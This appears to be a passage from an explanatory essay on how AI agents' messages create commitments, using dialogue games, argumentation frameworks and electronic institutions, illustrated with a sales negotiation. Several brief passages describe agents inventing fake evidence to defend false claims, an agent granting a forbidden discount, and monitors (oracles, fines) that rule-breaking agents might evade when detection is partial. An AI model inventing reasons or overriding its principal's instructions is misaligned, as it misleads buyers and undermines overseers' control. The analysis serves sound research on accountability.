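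Crossing messages can also leave the parties disagreeing about whether an offer stands. Suppose the seller hears nothing and resends his offer while the buyer's rejection is on its way. The buyer sees the offer last, while the seller sees the rejection last. Chopra and Singh deal with this by giving a repeated offer no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before. A seller who wants to try the same terms again must mark the deal as new, for instance with a new order number.

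Their rules also require a creditor who learns that the condition has been met to tell the debtor, and a debtor who learns that the outcome has occurred to tell the creditor. Suppose the seller promised the buyer a discount if the warehouse finds damaged units. If the manager reported the damage only to the buyer, the buyer would have to tell the seller.

Chopra and Singh prove that under these rules the debtor always recognises any commitment that the creditor counts on, once all messages have arrived and both sides have sent the notices they owe. Neither party has to wait for the other's approval before acting. The proof assumes that no messages are lost and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. It does not cover the reverse case, in which the debtor recognises a commitment that the creditor does not count on. Chopra and Singh consider this case harmless, which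 is true for the buyer, but a seller who keeps reserving stock for her may lose another sale.

The rules also do not stop cheating, which Chopra and Singh set aside as a separate problem. If a confirmation overrides a withdrawal, a buyer who has already read the withdrawal can still send a confirmation and pretend that the two messages crossed in transit. The seller cannot disprove this from the order in which messages reached him. A timestamp from a party they both trust would help.

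### What current tools add

*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) presents software that relaxes the assumptions about the network. Its protocols state what information an agent must have before it can send a message, and what information the message adds. In the paper's example, after a buyer requests an item, the buyer may pay and the seller may ship in either order. A payment can even arrive before the request it belongs to. Duplicate messages do no harm because they add no information.

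A tool called Tango checks such a protocol before anyone writes an agent. It tests whether every run can complete and whether two messages could give conflicting values for the same piece of information. The purchase example has 12 possible full sequences, which Tango reduces to one for these checks. In a deliberately faulty version, the buyer's message and the seller's message could both set the value "paid", and no message set the shipping status. Tango found both errors and gave a sequence of messages showing each.

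Kiko helps programmers write the agents. It tracks what an agent has sent and received and gives the agent's decision code a set of partly completed forms, each of which would be a legal message once filled in. It checks the completed forms against one another before sending them. Mandrake, another tool, handles messages that may have gone missing. A seller who has shipped but not received payment cannot tell whether the payment is late or the buyer never sent it, so he can set Mandrake to send up to five daily reminders.

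These three tools deal with which messages an agent may send, and Chopra and colleagues rate them all as stable. The software that tracks the parties' commitments is less mature. Cupid, which they rate as beta, turns definitions of commitments into queries over a database of messages, so a seller could check which price promises are still open. Azorus, which is at the alpha stage, lets an agent use the state of its commitments when deciding what to do. A business could adopt the checks on message order today with more confidence than the tools for tracking commitments.

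Chopra and colleagues also criticise current frameworks for agents built on language models, which usually arrange the agents in a fixed workflow. They argue that this rigidity will hold capable agents back when something unexpected happens. They promote their own alternative but report no experiment comparing the two.

### Who decides which words create a commitment

All these methods assume that someone has already defined how a message affects the commitments. In the 2011 collection, Singh shows that this is a large assumption, using the example of a price quote. On a stock exchange, a quote may report the last trade and carry no commitment. In an ordinary shop, it is a firm offer. In an auction, it can both report the last bid and guarantee precedence to anyone who exceeds it. He concludes that no short list of message types can have the same meaning everywhere, and that each community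 of users should define its own.

For agents that exchange fixed message types, a designer can define how each message affects the parties' commitments in a few lines. In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh define an offer as creating a commitment by the merchant, an acceptance as creating one by the customer, and a rejection as releasing the merchant. Messages reporting delivery or payment state facts, which then detach or discharge the commitments. If the merchant's agent writes ordinary English, someone first has to classify "we hold the price" as one of these types, and the customer may not accept the classification.

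Jones and Artikis think this exposes a gap in the theory. Communication depends on conventions about what words do, and they do not see how commitments could explain those conventions. Fornara and Colombetti accept that conventions determine which commitments a message creates, but see no conflict with their own approach. Singh suggests that an agent adopts a community's conventions by committing to them. This looks circular, because a convention is already needed to determine what counts as making that commitment. The 2011 contributors nevertheless agree that the meaning of messages in open systems must be based on social notions, not mental ones. Several of them had built their own work on commitments, but they leave open when commitments are enough and when a designer also needs other notions, such as the institutional power to create official facts.

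## The view that agents may say only what they can defend

When the seller's agent writes "40 units are in stock", the buyer can ask "How do you know?" A human seller would then owe her an answer. He could show her a stock report, refer her to the warehouse manager or withdraw the claim. The third view bases its rule on this duty to answer.

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili separates two duties that philosophers have often treated as one under the word "commitment". One is accountability: others may criticise the speaker if the claim turns out to be false. The other is discursive responsibility, a duty to show that the claim is true if legitimately challenged, or else withdraw it. A guess creates a weaker responsibility. If the agent had written "I guess there are 40", the buyer could still ask why it thought so, but the agent could dismiss "do you really know that?" by replying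 that it was only guessing, which it cannot do after a flat assertion.

The buyer can check this duty more easily than a duty to believe, because she can see whether the agent has answered. She can also ask for reasons on Monday, before she cancels her order with another supplier, and the answer may help her even if the agent is honest. If the agent cites last night's stock report, she knows to ask whether anything has left the warehouse since.

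### Commitment stores and kinds of dialogue

The modern study of these duties began around 1970 with the philosopher Charles Hamblin. He gave each speaker a commitment store, a list of the statements the speaker has committed to during the dialogue. Hamblin wrote that a speaker's store "need not correspond with his real beliefs" (quoted in McBurney and Parsons, 2009, *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*). Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of a defendant who defends his innocence in court although he knows he is guilty. An entry in the store obliges the speaker to defend a statement, whereas a promise obliges him to act.

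In software, the store is usually a database that every participant can read, which makes contradictions easy to find. If the seller's agent tells the buyer there are 40 units and later tells the manager there are 25, both figures are in its store. Some systems forbid the second statement until the speaker has retracted the first. In a system the philosopher Jim Mackenzie published in 1979, a speaker may contradict himself, but the other party can then demand that he retract one of the conflicting statements.

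The kind of conversation partly determines when a speaker owes reasons. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six kinds by what the participants know at the start, what each wants and what they want together. The buyer starts an information-seeking dialogue when she asks how many units there are because she thinks the seller's agent knows. The agent and the manager conduct an inquiry when they try to find out why two counts differ. Persuasion begins when the buyer doubts the figure and the agent tries to convince her. The parties may also negotiate over the price, deliberate about how to ship the goods, or quarrel, which Walton and Krabbe call eristic dialogue.

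A purchase usually mixes several kinds of dialogue. In McBurney and Parsons's example, a buyer first asks for information, the seller then tries to persuade her that some feature matters, and finally they negotiate. The two may not notice when one phase ends and the next begins, but the change affects their duty to give reasons. If the seller says that 40 units are in stock, he has made a claim and should be able to support it. Asking for $5,000 is an offer, and it seems enough if he can defend the facts he cites in its favour, such as a rise in his costs.

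### The rules of a dialogue game

A dialogue game is a set of rules for such a conversation. McBurney and Parsons describe seven parts, which specify how the dialogue starts, which moves exist, when each is allowed or required, what each adds to the stores, what happens when entries conflict, who may speak next, and when the dialogue ends. Prakken's review lists the moves that most systems share, though often under different names.

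| Move | Effect on the speaker's store | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Adds p | Ask why p, claim the opposite, or concede p |
| Ask why p | None | Give reasons for p, or retract p |
| Give reasons for p | Adds the reasons, and in some systems p itself | Ask why about one of the reasons, or concede it |
| Concede p | Adds p | None |
| Retract p | Removes p | None |

McBurney and Parsons also designed Fatio, a protocol that adds five moves to FIPA's 22 message types because FIPA's language does not support argument. The moves are *assert*, *question*, *challenge*, *justify* and *retract*. An agent that asserts something takes on a duty to justify it, and the protocol records that duty in a store. If another agent questions or challenges the assertion, the speaker must justify it immediately.

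To *assert* a statement in Fatio, an agent must want the others to think that it believes the statement, but it need not believe it. A lying agent therefore makes a valid assertion and must then defend it. This improves on FIPA's *inform*, which a liar, strictly speaking, cannot perform.

Prakken warns that these rules impose "obligations" only in a loose sense. Some protocols let a speaker ignore an irrelevant challenge, or postpone an answer that may become unnecessary. He writes that, strictly, a participant's only duty is to make an allowed move when it is his turn. A designer who wants the seller's agent to answer every question about stock must therefore write a protocol in which answering is the only allowed move after such a question.

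### Which claims survive

The usual method for working out which claims still stand after the parties have exchanged reasons comes from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. He considered only which arguments attack which, not their content. An argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R lists the attacks between them. A set S of arguments defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker.

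Dung defined several ways to choose the surviving arguments. The most cautious gives a single answer, the grounded extension. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compute it by starting from the empty set and repeatedly collecting everything that the current set defends:

`E₀ = ∅`

`Eₖ₊₁ = {a ∈ A : every attacker of a is attacked by some member of Eₖ}`

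The first round accepts the arguments that have no attackers. The second adds those whose attackers are all attacked by arguments accepted in the first. The procedure continues in this way until a round adds nothing new.

Three arguments arise from the seller's claim about stock. Dung's framework has no separate relation for support, so the evidence for a claim is part of the argument.

- Report: last night's stock report lists 40 units, so 40 units are in stock.
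- Notice: a newer shipping notice records that 15 units left this morning, so the report is out of date and there are not 40.
- Correction: the warehouse has since corrected the notice, because the 15 units were a different product.

The notice attacks the report, and the correction attacks the notice.

| Arguments so far | First round | Second round | "40 units are in stock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Report | No change | Survives |
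| Report, notice | Notice | No change | Defeated |
| Report, notice, correction | Correction | Correction, report | Survives |

In the last row, the first round accepts only the correction, because nobody attacks it. The correction defeats the notice, which was the only attacker of the report, so the second round accepts the report too. If the buyer then shows that the correction came from someone with no access to the stock system, her argument defeats the correction, the notice is accepted again, and the claim is defeated.

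The result depends on which documents are taken to attack which. Here the notice attacks the report because the notice is newer. If the two were equally recent, each might attack the other, and without the correction, neither would be accepted in the first round. The seller's agent could then defend neither "40 units are in stock" nor its denial.

A claim that is defensible at ten o'clock can thus become indefensible by eleven. Under the common rules, the seller's agent has to retract the claim only if somebody challenges it. A buyer who accepted the figure at ten and left the thread would not hear about the notice. To protect her, a protocol would also have to require agents to withdraw a claim unprompted once they can no longer defend it.

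### Three grades of permission to assert

In *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002) made what an agent may assert depend on what arguments it can build. Each agent has a private knowledge base, which may contain contradictions, and can also use what is in the other party's public store. An argument consists of a conclusion and a smallest consistent set of facts that implies it. Some facts rank as more reliable than others, and an argument is only as strong as its least reliable fact.

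A confident agent may assert any claim it can build an argument for, while a thoughtful agent may do so only if that argument is in the grounded extension. Prakken's review includes an intermediate grade from the same group's work, the careful agent, which may assert a claim if it has an argument for it and no stronger argument against it. The table shows what each agent may do with the claim that 40 units are in stock, assuming that later evidence is more reliable than the report.

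| What the agent has on file | Confident | Careful | Thoughtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock report | May assert | May assert | May assert |
| Report and shipping notice | May assert | May not | May not |
| Report, notice and correction | May assert | May not | May assert |
| Report, and a message that last night's scanner was faulty | May assert | May assert | May not |

The careful agent looks only for a stronger argument that there are not 40 units. In the third row, it finds the notice and does not check whether anything has defeated it. In the fourth row, it finds no such argument, because a faulty scanner undermines the report without showing the true number. The thoughtful agent gets both cases right but has more work to do.

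Listeners are classified by matching standards. A credulous agent accepts any claim that comes with an argument, a cautious agent accepts the claim unless it has a stronger argument for the opposite, and a skeptical agent accepts the claim only if the argument survives every attack the agent can find.

Parsons and colleagues wrote protocols for information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion between two agents. In the persuasion protocol, one agent makes a claim, and the other accepts it, asserts the opposite or challenges it. After a challenge, the first agent states its supporting facts, and the other has the same choice about each. Parsons and colleagues proved that dialogues under all three protocols end, because each agent has finitely many facts and may not repeat a move. They also proved that a confident or thoughtful agent can always answer a challenge, since it never asserts anything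 without an argument.

But a dialogue can end without a good result. Suppose the seller's agent knows that the goods can arrive by Friday if either the seller's van or a courier is free, and the manager knows that a courier is free, so together they can answer the buyer's question. If the agent mentions the van first, the agents never consider the courier under the inquiry protocol. Parsons and colleagues suggest letting agents state all the relevant possibilities at once, or go back and try another.

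The calculations can also be very slow. To find an argument, an agent may have to search subsets of its knowledge base, and 30 facts have about a billion subsets. Parsons and colleagues showed that, in ordinary propositional logic, deciding whether an argument for a given claim exists is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Deciding whether anything attacks the argument's support is equally hard. Even a confident agent therefore faces an intractable problem in the worst case, and a thoughtful one must also check for attackers.

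These results are less worrying for a warehouse, where a few simple rules connect records to claims. Most of the difficulty is in finding the arguments. Once the graph is drawn, the grounded extension is easy to compute, because every round except the last adds at least one argument.

The buyer also cannot check whether a seller's agent is thoughtful or merely confident, because an agent's grade depends on its private knowledge base. Prakken says that protocols with such rules lack a public semantics, so Singh's objection to the mental view applies to them too. A seller can still require its own agent to be thoughtful, but strangers can enforce only the public part of the view. They can require an agent to give reasons when asked, and they can require those reasons to stand up to the other reasons in the record.

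### Arguing with language models

A language model can write reasons for almost anything, so some researchers use formal argumentation to test whether the reasons are consistent. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes an approach in which the model turns ordinary text into arguments and attacks between them, and a conventional program computes which arguments survive. Users can add, remove, strengthen or weaken an argument and see how the outcome changes. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a working system for yes-or-no decisions, based on a method called ArgLLM, that lets people contest the arguments behind a decision.

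Some evidence suggests that models should not do the computing themselves. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 artificial problems. Each problem supplies premises, rules and preferences between them. The twelve kinds of task include working out which claims survive, predicting what changes after an update, and constructing a counterargument. A separate program checks every answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completely solved 45.0% of the problems, including 57.5% of those in the five structurally simplest configurations and 35.0% of those in the five most complex. At their best settings, Qwen3.8 27B solved 39.2% and GPT-OSS 120B solved 29.0%. Most of these problems are far more intricate than the stock example, so a low score does not mean that a model would misjudge a chain of three arguments. Even so, a program can do the same calculation exactly and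 with little computing power.

Han and colleagues tested whether formal argumentation improves a model's decisions. In Qnt-Arg, their method for debates, a model assigns each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1, and a formula adjusts it for the arguments that support or attack it. For a claim with starting strength β, let d be the product of (1 − strength) over its attackers, minus the same product over its supporters, where an empty product counts as 1. The claim's final strength is β + (1 − β)d if d is positive and β + βd if it is negative. A claim that ends at 0.5 or more counts as true.

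Suppose the stock claim starts at 0.5, the report at 0.8, the notice at 0.9 and the correction at 0.7. The report alone raises the claim to 0.9. The notice then lowers it to 0.45, which counts as false. The correction weakens the notice from 0.9 to 0.27, and the claim recovers to about 0.77. The pattern matches the grounded extension. However, if the model had given the notice 0.7 instead of 0.9, the claim would have fallen only to 0.55 and counted as true even before the correction arrived. The arithmetic can be checked, but the starting strengths are still a model's judgement.

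The experiment tested how well each system could predict the result of a debate, such as which side won a formal debate or whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the debates with the outcome removed and wrote arguments from each speaker's perspective, and a second model, Perplexity Decider, scored those arguments. Over six datasets, Qnt-Arg was right 78.41% of the time, compared with 74.38% for DeepSeek alone and 76.99% for Perplexity Decider alone, so it beat the better single model by only 1.42 percentage points. Qnt-Arg used Perplexity Decider's direct estimate as the claim's starting strength, and accuracy fell when Han and colleagues replaced that estimate with a neutral 0.5, so part of Qnt-Arg's success came from the estimate. ArgLLM scored about 65%, well below either model alone. Dejl and colleagues report that ArgLLM competes with leading techniques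 at verifying claims, so its value seems to depend on the task.

For fact-checking, Han and colleagues used the grounded extension, treating each retrieved document as one argument. When two documents contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and the final model's input shows which documents survived. A version that discarded the defeated documents beat ordinary use of retrieved evidence in all six settings and reached 87.50% in its best one. But keeping the defeated documents worked better on one of the three datasets. Equally credible documents do not attack each other even when they contradict each other, so a report of 40 units and a notice of 25 could both survive.

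These studies measure whether arguments help a model reach the right answer, but they do not test whether an agent makes fewer false claims when it expects to defend them. Evidence that it does would support this view most strongly.

### False claims and invented reasons

A rule that permits agents to say whatever they can defend also permits some false claims. Suppose a stock report lists 40 units, but a thief took fifteen overnight and nobody has noticed. An agent that claims 40 units are in stock can answer every challenge, and no document contradicts it, but the claim is false.

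Marsili's distinction provides a reply. The speaker has a duty to give reasons and is also accountable for falsehood, so a good defence on Monday does not excuse the seller from criticism when only 25 units arrive. The reasons are useful afterwards because they show that the agent relied on the report, and the seller can see that its mistake was to trust a count that nobody had repeated. But the buyer is still 15 units short, and the duty to give reasons does not settle who should bear that loss.

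Invented reasons are a more serious problem. A language model could support its figure by citing a recount at 9:15 that never took place. Dung's framework evaluates arguments only by the attacks between them, so an invented recount carries as much weight as a real one. The proof that agents can always answer a challenge assumed that they draw their premises from a fixed knowledge base, but an agent that makes up its premises can always answer too.

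Training may make agents better at defending claims. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using their checking program to provide the reward, and its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It improved most on tasks that require it to construct something, a group that includes changing a set of premises and rules until an attacked claim counts as justified. The skill that could help an honest agent find the best case for a true claim could also help a dishonest one defend a false claim.

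The best remedy is to restrict where reasons may come from. Prakken's general scheme lets a dialogue have a context, a body of knowledge that the parties treat as fixed and undisputed. A buyer and a seller could agree that only entries in the warehouse database count as evidence about stock, and a program could look up each entry that the agent cites. This check would immediately rule out the imaginary recount. It works for stock levels and delivery dates, but it would help little with a claim such as "demand is about to rise", because there is no agreed register to check it against.

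An agent might also give a real and relevant reason that played no part in producing its claim. On this view, that is not a fault, because the claim should be judged by the reason given for it. A buyer who only wants 40 units can agree. But if she is deciding how far to trust the agent's next claim, she has more reason to care how it arrived at this one.

### Challenges without end

A duty to answer also gives power to whoever asks the questions. Prakken describes the simplest abuse, in which one party asks why p, receives q as the reason, asks why q, and continues indefinitely. Software can do this using almost no resources. A competitor could occupy a seller's agent all day, or a buyer could keep questioning a price until the seller gives in.

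Parsons and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding repetition and limiting agents to a finite set of facts. Prakken notes that proving that dialogues end generally requires some such limit on premises. An agreed context therefore helps prevent endless questions as well as invented reasons, because the questions stop at a fact both sides accepted in advance.

Another remedy is to require more of challengers. In Fatio, an agent that challenges a claim takes on a duty to justify not accepting it. But the protocol's *question* move demands the same immediate justification without creating that duty for the questioner. An agent that wanted to flood the seller would use *question* instead, so a designer would have to limit that move as well.

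Relevance rules help against a different tactic, wandering from one topic to another. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) proposes a framework in which each move must either attack or surrender to an earlier move by the other side. Marsili adds that a challenge is redundant when the conversation has already settled the answer. If the seller's agent has shown the buyer a signed count, it does not have to do so again ten minutes later. Somebody still has to decide whether the count settled the matter, and a hostile buyer will say it did not.

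Too many claims can be as harmful as too many challenges. In Mackenzie's system, silence counts as consent, so each claim enters the hearer's commitment store as well as the speaker's, and the hearer can remove it only by challenging it. This is a reasonable way to keep a discussion between two philosophers moving, but a human buyer dealing with a sales agent that writes a thousand words a minute would be on record as accepting every sentence she had no time to read. The more common rule, under which a claim enters the hearer's store only if the hearer explicitly concedes it, is much safer for people who deal with software.

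### More than two speakers

The proofs by Parsons and colleagues concern two agents, but the sales thread has four parties. If the buyer asks why she should believe the figure of 40, it is unclear who has to answer, the seller's agent or the manager whose count it passed on. Marsili allows a speaker to respond by deferring to the person whose word he relied on, so the agent may refer the buyer to the manager.

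The manager must then defend the figure only if he asserted it. Walton and Krabbe distinguish assertions, which carry a duty to defend, from concessions, which do not. The manager owes reasons if he wrote "there are 40", but not if he only conceded the figure by replying "fine" when the agent mentioned it. In that case, the agent could refer the buyer to the manager, and the manager could refer her back. A protocol can prevent this by releasing the agent from its duty only when the manager asserts the figure himself.

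Turn-taking also becomes harder. FIPA lets any agent speak at any time, so three parties may challenge the same claim before the agent that made it has replied. A rule that requires an immediate answer to each challenge cannot work as written. One public answer should be enough if all three raise the same doubt, but their doubts may differ. For example, the buyer may doubt the report while her agent doubts the correction.

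The burden of proof also changes when there are several hearers, because some may accept a claim while others do not. In the two-party persuasion protocol, the burden lies with the agent making the claim, so if both sides have equally strong arguments, the hearer stays unconvinced and the claimant fails. Under what Prakken calls pure persuasion, a proponent wins only if everyone who took a side ends up committed to the claim, so one holdout can deny the seller's agent a win. The alternative is to let a neutral third party decide, as a court does when it convicts a defendant who still maintains his innocence. The four parties could appoint an independent warehouse inspector to decide, but his ruling would count because they had appointed him, even if he gave poor reasons for it.

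## The view that institutions decide which words count

On the institutional view, rules about what an agent may say should attach to roles, because a speaker's role determines whether the words take effect. When an auctioneer says "sold", the highest bidder gets the lot, even if the auctioneer was hoping for one more bid. If someone else in the room shouts the same word, nothing happens, even if he sincerely believes the bidding has ended and has good reasons for thinking so.

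The same price quote can be a firm offer in one place and not binding in another. The theory of public commitments left this problem to each community of users. This view also addresses it, because a designer who writes down the rules of a place can decide in advance whose "we hold the price" will bind the seller.

### From a raised hand to a debt

Searle gave these rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". In an auction room, raising a hand counts as making a bid. He called such rules constitutive because the activity depends on them. Without the auction rule, people could raise their hands but not bid. A regulative rule, such as a ban on sellers bidding for their own goods, only limits what people do within the activity.

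*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on multi-agent systems, treats an institution as a set of related counts-as rules, which build institutional facts out of "brute" facts such as sounds and movements. The output of one rule can be the input of the next. A raised hand counts as a bid, the auctioneer's "sold" turns the highest bid into a sale, and the sale obliges the buyer to pay the price.

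An institution can arise from legislation, a contract between agents, or social acceptance. A contract is the most practical option for the four parties in the sales thread. They could agree that a message from the seller's agent naming a price and a deadline counts as an offer, and that a "yes" from the buyer's agent counts as a confirmation.

### Power, permission and ability

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave a formal account of what the auctioneer has and the man at the back lacks. They called it institutionalised power. In a simplified version of their notation, an agent x has the power to establish an official fact F if the rules of institution s include a conditional of this form:

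`E_x A ⇒_s F`

`E_x A` means that x brings about A, for instance that x says "sold". The arrow means that, in institution s, doing so counts as establishing F. Jones and Sergot distinguished this power to establish F from permission and practical ability, although English speakers use "can" for all three.

Suppose the seller's agent tries to cut the buyer's price by 10%, from $5,000 to $4,500. In each case below, the agent lacks exactly one of the three.

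| What the agent lacks | Situation | Price afterwards | Did the agent break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The seller tells the agent to offer the discount, and it does, but under the contract with the buyer only the sales manager can change a price | $5,000 | No |
| Permission | Under the contract the agent can change prices, but the seller has told it to give no discounts this month, and it gives one anyway | $4,500 | Yes |
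| Ability | Under the contract the agent can change prices through the order system, and the seller wants it to, but its login has expired | $5,000 | No |

The buyer can tell the first case from the second by reading the contract, but not from the message alone. She does not need to know the seller's private instructions to its agent, because they affect only permission.

The second case is more worrying for the seller, because its ban did not stop the discount from taking effect and penalising the agent will not bring back the $500. To prevent unwanted discounts, the seller has to remove the agent's power to grant them, which means changing the rules it shares with the buyer. A system prompt that forbids discounts does not remove that power, because the buyer never agreed to the prompt and probably never saw it.

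### Building an institution out of messages

Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona developed these ideas into software they call electronic institutions. In *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005) assume that the participants, whether people or programs, persist over time, have identities and can take on commitments. They also assume that every interaction is a speech act or carries a message that labels it as one, and that only the participants' messages can change the shared environment.

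The designer first fixes a vocabulary and a set of roles. Every message has the form `ι(speaker, hearer, φ, t)`, where `ι` is the force, such as declaring, requesting or promising, `φ` is the content and `t` is the time. Only the institution's own staff agents may take internal roles, such as auctioneer. Outside agents may take external roles, such as buyer. All agents in a role have the same rights and duties. The designer can also forbid agents from holding two particular roles at once, or give one role authority over another.

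The designer then draws each kind of conversation, called a scene, as a graph. Each node is a state of the conversation, and each edge is labelled with a message or a time limit. The conversation moves to another state when a participant sends the message or the time runs out. An edge can have a condition based on what participants have already said. In an English auction, for example, a buyer's bid must be higher than the last one. The designer also specifies how many agents may play each role in the scene and in which states they may enter or leave. The same message can have different meanings in different scenes.

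Agents move between scenes through connections that depend on their roles. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a market in which traders first gather in one meeting room. When enough of them want to trade the same commodity, a staff agent opens a trading room for it, and each trader enters as either a buyer or a seller. Several trading rooms can run at once. Some connections let an agent choose where to go next, while others make it wait for the rest of a group.

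Norms carry obligations from one scene to another. Under a norm, if agents have sent certain messages in certain scenes and some further conditions hold, a particular agent must send a particular message in a particular scene. For example, a winning bid in the trading room can oblige the buyer to pay in a later scene.

### A mediator between each agent and the rest

Designers use ISLANDER, a graphical tool, to draw the roles, scenes and norms and check them for errors. A companion program simulates the institution before anyone uses it, and another generates outline code for participating agents. AMELI then runs the finished specification.

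Under AMELI, each agent sends all its messages through a mediator called a governor. AMELI accepts a message only if it matches an edge leaving the scene's current state and meets that edge's conditions. It then moves the scene to its next state and records any new values, such as the amount of a bid. It also keeps a list of each agent's outstanding obligations, adding one when a norm applies and removing it when the agent has sent the required message.

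AMELI can run any institution specified in ISLANDER and accepts agents written in any programming language. Esteva and colleagues designed it for agents that different people have built for their own purposes and that may be fraudulent. It never has to determine what an agent believes, so Singh's objection to the mental view does not apply. Filtering also closes the gap between power and ability for messages, since an agent cannot deliver a message that its role does not allow, but filtering does not force an agent to meet its obligations. A buyer who owes a payment message may never send it. AMELI then has a record of the debt, and somebody must decide what to do about it.

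### The price offer as a scene

The seller's price offer needs only a small scene. The human buyer and her agent have different roles, because she appointed the agent only to confirm orders.

| State | Message or event | Who may send it | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Offer to hold price p until Friday if the buyer confirms by Wednesday | Seller's agent, if p is at or above the sales manager's minimum | Offered |
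| Offered | Confirm | Buyer or her agent | Held |
| Offered | Withdraw | Seller's agent | Closed |
| Offered | Wednesday ends | Nobody (time limit) | Closed |
| Held | Order at price p | Buyer or her agent | Ordered |
| Held | Release | Buyer only | Closed |
| Held | Friday ends | Nobody (time limit) | Closed |

One norm connects this scene to a payment scene. If the buyer has ordered at price p and the seller's agent has not yet invoiced her for p, it must do so:

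`done(price, order(buyer, seller, p)) ∧ ¬done(payment, invoice(seller, buyer, p)) → obl(seller, invoice(seller, buyer, p), payment)`

Norms of this kind can only require an agent to send a message, so they cannot require it to hold a price, which means not sending one. The graph enforces the hold instead, because no edge leads from "Held" to a higher price. When the buyer's agent writes "no need to hold the price", the message has no effect, because only the buyer may release the seller. The warehouse manager's "that price is only good until Thursday" matches no edge.

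The scene also prevents the disagreement that arose when a confirmation and a withdrawal crossed, because there is now only one record, and whichever message reaches it first takes effect. If the buyer's confirmation arrives after the seller's withdrawal, it matches no edge, and the designer can have the mediator tell her so immediately. She may think this unfair, but she will not turn down another supplier in the belief that she has a deal. This certainty requires everyone to depend on the mediator.

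Events outside an electronic institution also have no effect inside it. If the seller telephones the buyer and promises her $4,800, the scene does not change. AMELI cannot stop the seller from sending an invoice for $5,500 by ordinary email.

### Commitments as institutional facts

Jones and Artikis had objected that commitments cannot explain the conventions on which communication depends. In *Agent Communication and Artificial Institutions* (2007), Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti treated making a commitment as an institutional act, which agents perform by exchanging messages under shared conventions. Commitments are then among the facts that conventions create, rather than the basis for them. A declaration, such as opening an auction, succeeds only if the speaker has the power to make it.

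Norms in these "artificial institutions" are rules that create or change commitments when events occur. In the sales thread, an order would trigger a norm that commits the seller to invoice at the agreed price. An agent that can reason about commitments can therefore work out both what a message does and what a norm requires. A commitment can also concern something other than sending a message. For example, an artificial institution can represent the seller's duty to make sure a technician calls tomorrow. The norms of an electronic institution can capture that duty only if the call counts as a message in some scene.

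### Governance graphs

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, apply the approach to agents built on language models and credit ISLANDER and AMELI as forerunners. They argue that training and prompts will not reliably constrain agents that develop their own goals, so the rules should sit in a public structure outside the agents. They call this structure a governance graph. Its nodes represent an agent's status, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, whereas the nodes in an ISLANDER scene represent stages of a conversation.

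A public document called the manifest lists the rules. Each rule follows a pattern that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised to analyse human institutions. It specifies who the rule applies to, which action it requires, permits or forbids, under what conditions, and what happens if the rule is broken. A rule for the sales thread might be "A seller's agent must not offer a price below the minimum without the sales manager's approval, or else it may make no offers for a week." Pierucci and colleagues point out that a prompt normally doesn't specify what happens if a rule is broken.

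A program called the oracle compares logs and messages with the manifest, and another, called the controller, imposes the penalties. For each status s, a function `κ_s : A → {0, 1}` assigns 1 to the actions still available to the agent and 0 to the rest. A suspended sales agent might still be able to answer questions about stock but not to make offers.

The simplest graph has two states, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose, such as how long a suspension lasts. It treats a small pricing error the same as deliberate fraud. Adding a warning state raises the number of settings to about nine, and adding fines as well raises it to at least eighteen. Finer distinctions therefore make the graph harder to set up and understand.

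The fines are meant to make violations unprofitable, so a fine must exceed Δu, the amount an agent would gain by breaking the rule. A seller's agent that could earn $400 by raising the price early would need to face a fine above $400. This calculation assumes that every violation is fined. If the oracle caught only half of all violations, an agent that maximized average profit would break the rule unless the fine exceeded $800.

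Pierucci and colleagues also claim that graphs make large groups of agents easier to check. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs that might interact badly, but a designer has to check the graph only once and then monitor each agent's status. This reduces the work only if the oracle can recognise violations. A program can easily compare a number with a minimum price, but deciding whether "I'm sure we can do something for you on price" is an unauthorised offer is much harder, and checking the shape of the graph does not help. A companion paper tests a governance graph on pricing agents in a simulated market.

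### Who may release an agent's promise

Language-model agents increasingly work in group conversations that have no mediator and no written rules about roles. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested what such agents do when they make a promise to one person and someone else tells them to forget it.

In each test, an assistant serves a team in a workplace chat channel. A colleague, say Alice, asks it to book a meeting room called Maple once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later a message cancels the request. After some unrelated conversation, the channel receives an automatic notice that the agenda is final, and the assistant either books the room or doesn't. It can also check whether the room is available or send Alice a private message. Its instructions list everyone's job title and manager.

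Wei and colleagues define the people with standing over a promise c, made to a creditor y, as follows:

`St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : the policy lets z release c}`

A colleague may therefore have standing over one booking but not the next. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones an agent might follow.

| What happens | Standing decides | Last speaker decides | Higher rank decides |
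|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cancels | Drop the promise | Drop | Drop |
| A colleague Alice named to decide cancels | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Another colleague cancels | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Alice's manager cancels | Keep, unless the policy gives managers this power | Drop | Drop |
| Alice cancels, then another colleague says to go ahead | Drop | Keep | Drop |

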